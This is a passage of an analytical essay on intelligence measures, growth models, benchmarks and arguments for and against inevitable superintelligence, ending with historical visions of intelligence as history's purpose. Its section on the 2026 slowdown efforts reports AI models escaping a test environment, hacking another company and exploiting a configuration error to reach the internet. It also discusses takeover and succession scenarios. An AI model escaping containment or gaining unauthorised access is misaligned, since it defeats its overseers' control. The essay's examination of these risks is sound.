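Chalmers assumes for most of his argument that a single measure can rank all minds. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007, and the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments comes from their work. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

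Here *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, and *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

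The measure does not account for the time and computation that thinking takes, so an agent that took a million years over each decision could get a perfect score. It also takes the rewards as given, without assessing whether the goals are worth achieving. No one can calculate *K* in general, so no person or machine has an exact score. The weights also depend somewhat on the choice of programming language.

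The scale also has a maximum, because the weights add up to no more than 1. If humans scored 0.4, no possible agent could score more than two and a half times as much, even one that outperformed them at everything. Phrases like "a thousand times more intelligent than a human" therefore depend on a choice of scale that people seldom state. Chalmers notes that an argument that works for one measure of intelligence can fail for its logarithm.

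François Chollet, the software engineer who created the machine-learning tool Keras, rejects the idea of general intelligence altogether. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance on average across all possible problems. MIRI replies that the real world is not a random sample of possible problems. Consider three ways to predict a coin that may not be fair:

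- A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule learns from experience. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is about 67 per cent after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a few hundred tosses it does nearly as well as the first rule on that rule's own coin, and it copes with other coins too.
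- A person can also spot a repeating pattern, such as one head followed by two tails, where Laplace's rule would only ever learn that a third of the tosses come up heads.

Each of the three is more general than the one before it if the world contains patterns. None of them would have an advantage in a world of pure chance, but brains would not have evolved in such a world.

Chollet's more interesting argument is that intelligence depends on a person's body, upbringing, tools and culture as well as their brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to control the arms, and children who grow up without human contact may never learn to speak. He concludes that better brains alone would achieve little, because the environment is what currently holds people back. He also argues that civilization as a whole, rather than any individual, builds AI, so no single AI will be able to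 build a better one by itself.

People achieved far more over the past 10,000 years while their brains shrank slightly, which supports him up to a point. But this also counts against a limit at the human level. If culture can so greatly increase what the same brain can do, then present human achievement is not a limit even for humans, and machines can use the same books, instruments and software.

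MIRI's main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything that people had learned about the game over thousands of years. Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because its rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games without physical experiments. Research that depends on such experiments, such as a ten-year drug trial, can't be sped up nearly as much. MIRI allows for this. It guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but had to wait for their experiments, research might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still fit half a century of work into a year.

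### How feedback decides the shape of growth

The argument between Chalmers and his critics is largely about how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. A simple equation makes the options clear. If *I* stands for intelligence on some scale, let it grow at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI^k$$

where *c* sets the initial speed and *k* the strength of the feedback. If *I* starts at 1 and *k* is not 1, the solution is

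$$I(t) = \big[1 + (1-k)\,ct\big]^{1/(1-k)}$$

With *k* = 1, the solution is ordinary exponential growth. The values below take *c* as 0.25 per year.

| Feedback | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3.5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = ½ | 1.27 | 1.56 | 2.07 | 5.06 |
| *k* = 1 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.40 | 12.2 |
| *k* = 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 8 | no value: infinite at 4 years |

When *k* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but *I* still grows without limit. Returns diminish more mildly here than with the gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent, whose total approaches a limit. When *k* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *k* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and *I* becomes infinite at a definite date. The bottom row of the table matches an example from 1996, quoted by Chalmers, in which machines double their speed after two years, again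 after one more year, then after six months and so on. These intervals add up to four years, but no physical quantity can become infinite, so in practice the equation would stop applying before then.

The value of *k* does not settle everything, because exponential growth can be fast or slow. Thorstad points out that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes only twenty. He argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect such fast growth to last.

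He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. The number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the pace of improvement only by spending far more.

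The chip figures show why this doesn't decide the matter. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If research became eighteen times harder over the same period, its difficulty grew roughly as the 0.2 power of the transistor count. With a fixed amount of research, *k* would be about 0.8, and progress would slow down. But if the chips themselves did the research, so that the amount of research rose in proportion to the number of transistors, *k* would be about 1.8, and progress would explode even though ideas were getting harder to find. Transistor counts are not intelligence, and nobody knows the corresponding numbers for AI. Still, the example shows that Thorstad's argument works only if better machines add too little research effort to make up for falling productivity.

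Bottlenecks could slow progress. If machines speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Building chip factories and power stations takes time, as does running experiments, and this is probably Thorstad's best reason to doubt an intelligence explosion within weeks. The usual reply is that clever agents look for ways around a bottleneck, as people have done in the economy for centuries. They often succeed, but it takes a while.

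Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and other measures of performance. If intelligence had grown as fast as the number of transistors, computers would be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which is hard to believe. But whether progress looks linear or explosive again depends on the scale, and chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

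### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

After one year, the three rows of the table differ by only a few per cent, less than the error in most measurements of ability. A ceiling is just as hard to see early on. Compare a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every period with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost the same but levels off at 1,000:

$$x_n = \frac{1000}{1 + 999/2^n}$$

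After five periods, the first is at 32 and the second at 31. After ten, they are at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen, at 32,768 and 970. Someone who measured both after five periods could not reliably tell which one had a ceiling or where that ceiling was.

World population went through something similar. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad recalls a famous model from 1960 that fitted past growth and projected an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations later projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The data up to 1960 contained little evidence of this slowdown.

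Rapid progress in AI doesn't show that intelligence has no limit, and a slowdown wouldn't show that the limit is near, because a new method can make progress speed up again.

### Where machines stand

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled every 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, but METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot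 reliably measure longer horizons.

That is a ceiling on the measurement, and it doesn't show whether the machines have one. In 2024, Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. The time horizon is now a fair candidate, although it mostly covers software tasks, and doubling the task length need not mean doubling intelligence.

Scores on two difficult tests rose even more abruptly. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) gave the best score of any leading model as 0.5 per cent. By September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used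 OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The gap between the two scores gives some support to the view of Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, since so much of the ability came from the model's surroundings. But OpenAI changed those surroundings far faster than evolution could have.

In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, corrected it in the meantime and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. Epoch has declared the test saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between better systems.

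Such results refute the claim that machines could never do these particular things. They are weaker evidence of general intelligence, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* illustrates with the chess computer Deep Blue. In terms of the Legg-Hutter measure, a benchmark estimates an agent's success in a handful of environments, which people chose partly because the answers are easy to mark. High scores in many unrelated environments are better evidence than one high score. The best evidence comes from environments that the developers could not prepare for, which ARC-AGI-3 is meant to provide. The ARC Prize Foundation itself does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

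A test that lasts a few hours is also a poor measure of learning over months. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) argues that a neural network tends to lose what it learned before when engineers train it on a new task, unless they also show it the old examples again. A language model can adapt to new information during a conversation, but its network doesn't change. People do worse than machines on many tests but keep most of what a new job teaches them. If the abilities of machines stay this uneven, machines may be far past the human level in mathematics while still below it in learning on the job, and there will be no single moment at which they overtake us.

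## Is the rise of machine intelligence inevitable?

Even if nothing in physics keeps machines at the human level, people might. Richard Sutton thinks they won't. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he gave a four-step argument:

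1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". This would be true even if people raised their own intelligence with implants or drugs and stayed in charge, with no machine replacing anyone. So even if all four steps hold, they don't establish that AI will replace humanity. Sutton also grants that some possible futures are bad.

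### Testing the four steps

The first step is true today, but countries can agree on a ban without a common government. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It helped that industry could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and nobody has a substitute for superintelligence. But an agreement on AI might need fewer parties, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models, on chips from even fewer manufacturers. The first step also has to remain true until superintelligence arrives, and if that takes a century, nobody knows what institutions will exist by then.

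The second step is plausible as long as research continues, because brains show that intelligence is physically possible. The argument may not need this step, since engineers have built today's large language models without understanding much of what happens inside them. But Sutton can't easily drop it. He considers language models a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from their own experience. If he is right, their rapid progress is weak evidence that researchers will soon figure out intelligence in his sense.

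On the third step, the limits on brains give no reason to expect machines to stop where people did. But researchers may not go further just because they can. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said these could be loosened as safety methods and human abilities improve. The company added that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Such statements are easy to make, but they show that a leading developer considers stopping possible.

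The fourth step is the weakest. It seems right between species, since the future of chimpanzees depends on people far more than on chimpanzees, but it seems much less plausible within our own. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb were probably cleverer on average than the politicians who decided how to use it. People also get power from property, office, allies and weapons.

A defender of Sutton can reply that the gap between superintelligence and us would be more like the gap between us and chimpanzees than the one between physicists and politicians. Resources are also useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with its own goals would have a reason to acquire them. This is a serious reply, but it requires that the gap be large, that the systems pursue their own goals, and that people lose control of them. If the systems remain tools, the power goes to their owners.

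Knowing that superintelligence will come "eventually" or "over time" also doesn't tell us whether it will come in the next five years. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone builds it, the chance that it happens within 200 years is about 98 per cent, but the chance that it happens within five years is only about 10 per cent.

Superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually only if the yearly chance of its arrival stays high enough. If that chance starts at 2 per cent and people reduce it by a fiftieth of its value every year, the chance that superintelligence ever arrives is only about 63 per cent.

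### A trend is not a law

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general version of this point in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where he attacked the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its course. A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, such as water boiling when it reaches 100 degrees at normal pressure. A trend is a fact about a particular time and place, such as the growth of a country's population over three centuries. It lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it, so even a trend that has lasted for centuries may reverse within a decade. Popper thought that people who predict history tend to forget those conditions, or fail to imagine that they could change.

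Despite its name, Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistor counts, is a trend in this sense because it depended on ever greater spending on research. The rise of machine intelligence also depends on investors, chips, electricity, researchers who want to do the work and governments that allow it.

Popper's distinction doesn't show that any of this is about to change. If we know what sustains a trend and have good reason to think those conditions will last, we can reasonably expect the trend to continue. Popper also argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say today what science will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. This argument is a good reason to distrust an exact date for Sutton's second step, but a weaker reason to doubt that researchers will ever reach it.

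Anyone who believes the rise of machine intelligence is inevitable has to name a condition that sustains the trend and that people can't remove. They usually name competition.

### Competition as the mechanism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate version. He argued that inventions build on earlier ones, so the steam mill had to come after the hand mill. He also noted that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and that hardly anyone invents things long before their time. But he thought determinism applies mainly to one period of history, when markets have freed technical change and the institutions that could guide it are still weak. On his account, better institutions could make determinism stop applying.

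The political theorist Langdon Winner doubted that technology had ever been beyond human control. His *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines why so many people feel that it is. He later described modern societies as sleepwalking, because people adopt a new system without asking how it will change their lives and then adjust their goals to what it can do. Nothing makes this process necessary, even though from the outside it looks as if technology is following its own course.

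Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, proposed what he calls the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He suggests that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. He does not say when or in what order this will happen. Bostrom admits that the conjecture could be false if some technologies are too hard to develop however long people try, or if people leave one undeveloped while they go on developing others.

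Nick Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters even if all of them are bound to come. For example, a vaccine is much more useful before an epidemic than after it.

None of this explains why people would develop a technology that many of them fear. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Countries that adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger tend to defeat the others, unless the others copy them. This can happen even if nobody wants the overall result. Japan's rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. The country's leaders had seen what happened to countries without industrial and military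 power, so they built both within about two generations.

Dafoe thinks both sides in the debate can be right, depending on the scale. In one laboratory over a few years, we see people making choices, while across the whole world over centuries, competition has eliminated many choices that weakened those who made them. This is the strongest form of determinism, but competition has less effect when a technology brings little advantage, or when rivals agree on limits and can check that everyone keeps to them.

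### Inventions that came twice, and some that never came

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. Their company, Mechanize, wants to automate the whole economy, and they argue that somebody will do it whatever Mechanize decides.

Much of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. British and German engineers each ran a jet engine in 1937, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such cases were the normal pattern in science. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separation,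 had irrigation, currency, a bureaucracy and the number zero, as the Spanish did.

The Aztecs did not have iron tools or carts. Craftsmen in the region put wheels on small clay figures, so people knew about the wheel, but they had no large animals to pull a cart. The same idea led to different technology under different conditions.

A bigger problem with the evidence from inventors is that all of them were trying. Suppose ten teams each have a 10 per cent chance per year of making some invention. The first success takes about 1.5 years on average. If one team drops out, the average delay is about five weeks. But if an agreement cuts every team's chance to 1 per cent, the first success takes more than ten years on average. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that one team makes little difference by quitting, but it is almost no evidence about what happens if every team holds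 back.

Human reproductive cloning is a case in which people did hold back. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by a similar method in 2018. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Many countries forbid human reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, so the restraint came about without a world government or even a universal law.

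Barnett and colleagues reply that a clone would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed. The first point is convincing, because few people want to clone a child, and a country that did so would gain nothing for twenty years, whereas a company with a better AI model can sell it within weeks. The second point is less convincing, because one could say "not yet" about any restraint, however long it had lasted.

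Biological weapons are a closer match, because governments wanted them. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans their development and stockpiling. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The treaty has no inspection system. The nuclear powers also probably gave up less than it seemed, because germs are hard to aim, may infect the attacker's own side and add little to a nuclear arsenal.

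AI would be harder to give up than biological weapons, since it earns money every day and governments see it as a source of power. But training the largest models may be easier to police, because it takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city, while a secret weapons laboratory can fit into an ordinary building. That advantage will shrink if researchers learn to train equally capable models with much less computing power.

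Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the real test, because they have no substitute. They point out that many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. Governments did not prevent the technology, but they largely limited its spread. A similar outcome for AI would leave a few countries with very capable machines, which would not prevent the kind of succession Sutton describes.

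The cases support the modest rule that a technology is harder to hold back when its advantages are larger and arrive sooner. Barnett and colleagues make the much stronger claim that efforts to prevent a technology with overwhelming advantages will fail. To test that claim, we would have to judge how large a technology's advantages are before we know whether people resisted it. Otherwise, we could always explain why people gave up a technology by saying it wasn't useful enough.

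### The attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One version had 1,171 signatures. According to the letter, the obstacle is competition, which puts each company and country under pressure not to slow down alone.

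The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, and that even its signatories disagreed about using that ability. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) quotes statements from OpenAI and Anthropic welcoming the idea.

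In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had cut off internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. It was the company's second pause in three months, as the Russian outlet The Insider (2026) noted. By early December, OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called the latest at the frontier.

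Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used the time to make the systems safer.

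Anthropic then postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and as of early December the delay could still grow longer. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also introduced a trial 14-day waiting period before researchers may use a new model to help develop the next one. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wants a law because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

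The US government refused to slow AI development. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (MPR News, 2026) reports that President Trump said the warnings were exaggerated. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI leadership as a contest with China. In November he told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI. He also said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that at least minimal safeguards were good, but HuffPost Greece (2026) reports that they hadn't defined "minimal".

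So far this looks much as Dafoe's theory would predict. The companies slowed down briefly, OpenAI complained of a "real competitive cost", and both it and Anthropic asked for rules that would bind their rivals. But unlike a stream, the companies did stop or postpone work that they could have continued. Nobody has tested coordinated restraint, because the government best placed to require it chose not to, though it had the power. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that only days before the Shenzhen speech, the same government had moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips.

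The contest with China may also leave more room for a slowdown than Trump assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, and a lead of months is too short for a slowdown of many years.

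People who want to slow down disagree mainly about whether to stop completely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to pause now and governments to seek a deal with China. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

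Belief in inevitability can keep the race going. Suppose each company would prefer to slow down if the others did, but would rather race than be the only one to stop. They will race if they all expect a race, but they may all slow down if they can check on each other. If each company would instead race even when it knew the others had stopped, only enforcement would help. The companies' public statements fit the first case, but they are a poor guide to what the companies would do if a rival stopped.

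### How, when and on whose terms

Even if superintelligence is inevitable, it doesn't follow that we should hurry. Death is inevitable, and people still care about when and how it happens. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They want to speed up automation because they expect it to bring cures and abundance, but whether that is a good reason depends on the benefits and risks of automation, not on whether it is inevitable. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

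A society can also adopt the same machine on very different terms. Winner gives the example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California began to develop in the late 1940s. It lowered costs but was worthwhile only for large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s some 32,000 jobs had been lost. Perhaps somebody was always going to build such a machine, but Californians could still decide whether to compensate the workers, or to put public money into tools that small farms could use.

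More is at stake in such decisions with AI. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technological determinist, draws nearly the opposite lesson to that of Barnett and colleagues. If governments no longer need their citizens' work, citizens will have to rely on the kindness of their rulers or on whatever power they have left, and the essay considers neither reliable. Someone who is certain that the machines are coming therefore has more reason to settle who will control them while people still have some bargaining power from their work. Sutton told Patel that he wants any change to be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", but his four steps don't establish whether it will be.

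## Why have some thinkers seen greater intelligence as the purpose of history or the universe?

Sutton thinks that machines more intelligent than people are inevitable, and he sees them as the latest stage in a history that began with dust and stars. Philosophers and scientists have told similar stories for at least two centuries, first about human history, then about life and finally about the whole universe. Some say that history or the universe has a purpose, others claim only to have found a pattern, and a few argue from a pattern to a duty to continue it. All these stories depend on a mechanism that makes events run in one direction, and evidence can count against that mechanism even when it can't settle whether there is a purpose.

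### Reason in history

Hegel thought the purpose of history was freedom, and that intelligence mattered mainly as self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of history as "the process whereby the Spirit discovers itself and its own concept". He explained history's direction by what he called the cunning of reason. By this he meant that conquerors seeking glory and merchants seeking money unintentionally clear away old institutions and make room for freer ones.

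Hegel's account fits wars that destroy freedom as well as wars that spread it, because he could call the loss a necessary detour on the way to freedom. It is hard to think of any event that would have counted against him. He also thought that philosophy can understand an age only when that age is nearly over, so he made few predictions that could turn out wrong.

Marx made riskier predictions. He thought that a society's technology and resources determine who owns what and who works for whom, and that when the rules of ownership start to hold technology back, a revolution replaces them. He expected communism to replace capitalism this way, and for most of his life he expected this to happen first in the most industrial countries. The largest communist revolutions instead happened in Russia and China, where most people were peasants. Later Marxists had explanations for this, but Marx's law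 predicts very little if it needs a new explanation for each country.

Kant made a safer proposal, that we regard history *as if* nature had a plan for it. McCloughan (2003), in *Kant's Theory of Progress*, discusses the objection that history can't have a goal because nobody acts at the level of history as a whole. On the "as if" reading, Kant doesn't need such an actor. No event can refute a way of looking at history, though people may find it unhelpful. Kant still looked for evidence that hope for progress was reasonable. In 1798 he pointed to the people outside France who openly sympathized with the French Revolution, although this could get them into trouble. He took their sympathy as a sign that humanity has a moral disposition. He may have been right, but a moral disposition doesn't ensure progress, since many well-disposed people have lived in ages of decline.

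Kant's former student J. G. Herder had attacked this way of writing history in 1774. As McCloughan explains, Herder thought that every society has its own standards of virtue and happiness, and that historians who find one common endeavour in the past are reading the ideals of their own century into it. The objection also applies well to later thinkers who saw their own institutions or work as the culmination of history, as Hegel did with the kind of monarchy he lived under and as people who build computers tend to do with computers.

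### Life rising to mind

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer extended the idea of progress from human history to the whole universe. In an 1857 essay, two years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, he argued that all development goes from the uniform to the varied. A cloud of gas becomes a solar system, an egg becomes an animal with many organs, and a tribe of hunters becomes a nation with hundreds of trades. He thought this happens because every cause has more than one effect. When two bodies collide, they change course, make a sound, stir the air and grow warmer. Small differences therefore multiply, and nothing stays uniform for long. He thought minds also grow this way, as living things learn to adjust to events further away in space and time.

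Parasites that have lost their eyes and guts are evidence against Spencer's law as a rule for every lineage. His mechanism would also apply to an explosion, which has many effects but leaves nothing more organized than before. The philosopher G. E. Moore later attacked him for taking "more evolved" to mean "better".

Spencer believed that evolution leads to a state of balance, and he had assumed that this final state would also be the highest. In 1858 the physicist John Tyndall pointed out to him that a universe in complete balance would be dead, because life depends on differences in energy. Spencer wrote back that this had staggered him. He kept the theory but accepted that dissolution would follow evolution.

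Teilhard de Chardin imagined a more hopeful end. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he claimed that all matter has an inner side, a trace of consciousness that deepens as the matter becomes more complex. A "radial" energy, he thought, draws matter toward greater complexity. In his account, human minds now cover the Earth in a layer of thought, the noosphere, and because the planet is finite, they press closer together until they converge at the Omega Point. Teilhard believed that Omega already exists, is divine, and attracts evolution toward itself, so the convergence of minds fulfills a divine being's purpose.

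Nobody has found a way to measure radial energy, as the biologist Peter Medawar complained in a hostile review in 1961. But Teilhard also claimed that the growth of nervous systems reveals the main direction of evolution, and we can test this against fossils. Fossil brains support the claim for some groups of mammals but not for others, and most living things have no brain.

The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who also wrote about the noosphere, borrowed a bolder claim from the American geologist James Dwight Dana: the evolution of the nervous system sometimes pauses but never goes backwards. If brain size is the measure, a single lineage with a shrinking brain would refute this, and our own species is an example.

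Historians count Vernadsky among the Russian cosmists, a loose group who thought that humanity has a task in the universe. The earliest, Nikolai Fyodorov, was a Moscow librarian who died in 1903. He described nature as a blind force that kills everyone. He thought people should therefore use science to control it, bring all their ancestors back to life and settle other worlds to make room for them. Fyodorov didn't infer this purpose from a trend, so fossil evidence can't count against it. One can object that the task is impossible, because most of the information about the dead is gone, or that it is a bad idea.

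Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight, made the factual claim that highly developed beings had already spread through much of the universe. To explain why nobody has seen them, he suggested that they leave Earth alone so that it can develop in its own way. This might be true, but it also means that the lack of sightings can't count as evidence against his claim.

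### Machines as heirs

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler noticed that machines change in much the same way as living things. People keep the machines that serve them best and build more like them, in effect breeding them as they breed horses. He predicted that machines would succeed us and keep us as we keep domestic animals, probably quite kindly, and he urged his readers to destroy every machine immediately.

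Butler's letter predicted much the same succession as Sutton does, but recommended war against it. He was at least half joking, but the letter is a useful reminder that people can see the same pattern and disagree about how to respond to it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to machines replacing genes. His argument in *Mind Children* (1988) relies on a theory about the origin of life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first things to evolve were clay crystals, which gradually came to use carbon molecules until the molecules could copy themselves and no longer needed the clay. Moravec expected a similar takeover by machines. He thought that culture already passes on much of what matters to people, and that machines would in time carry it better than bodies can.

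There is little evidence that life began with clay, so the precedent may never have happened. Moravec estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10 trillion calculations per second, and expected a $1,000 computer to match this by 2030. Graphics cards that cost less than $1,000 reached that speed around 2017, but they didn't equal human intelligence, because a mind needs more than speed. The takeover he predicted also requires machines that can mine, manufacture and repair without human help, and nobody has built those. If they remain too hard or too expensive to build, machines will continue to depend on people.

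The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls greater intelligence and knowledge the purpose of the universe. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides the universe's history into six epochs, which *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* summarizes as physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the conquest of the whole universe. In his account, each epoch builds on the previous one's methods of handling information, so each arrives faster.

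Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a graph of milestones, such as the first cells, the first mammals and the printing press, on which the gaps between events shrink steadily toward the present. But the choice of milestones can produce this pattern by itself. If someone picks events from a billion, 100 million, 10 million and one million years ago, the gaps are 900 million, 90 million and 9 million years, each a tenth of the last. People tend to choose in roughly this way because they know more about recent events and care more about them. A scholar in 1500 with the same habit would have found that history was accelerating toward 1500. To test Kurzweil's claim, we would need to decide what counts as a milestone before looking at the dates. If the acceleration then disappeared, he would have lost his main evidence.

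Sutton's version, which he gives in the interview with Patel, has four stages: dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets can give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. The last step is a change from replication to design. People can make new intelligent beings by having children, but they don't understand how the children's intelligence works. They would understand a designed intelligence, so they could change it much faster and in more ways. Such machines might go on to design others.

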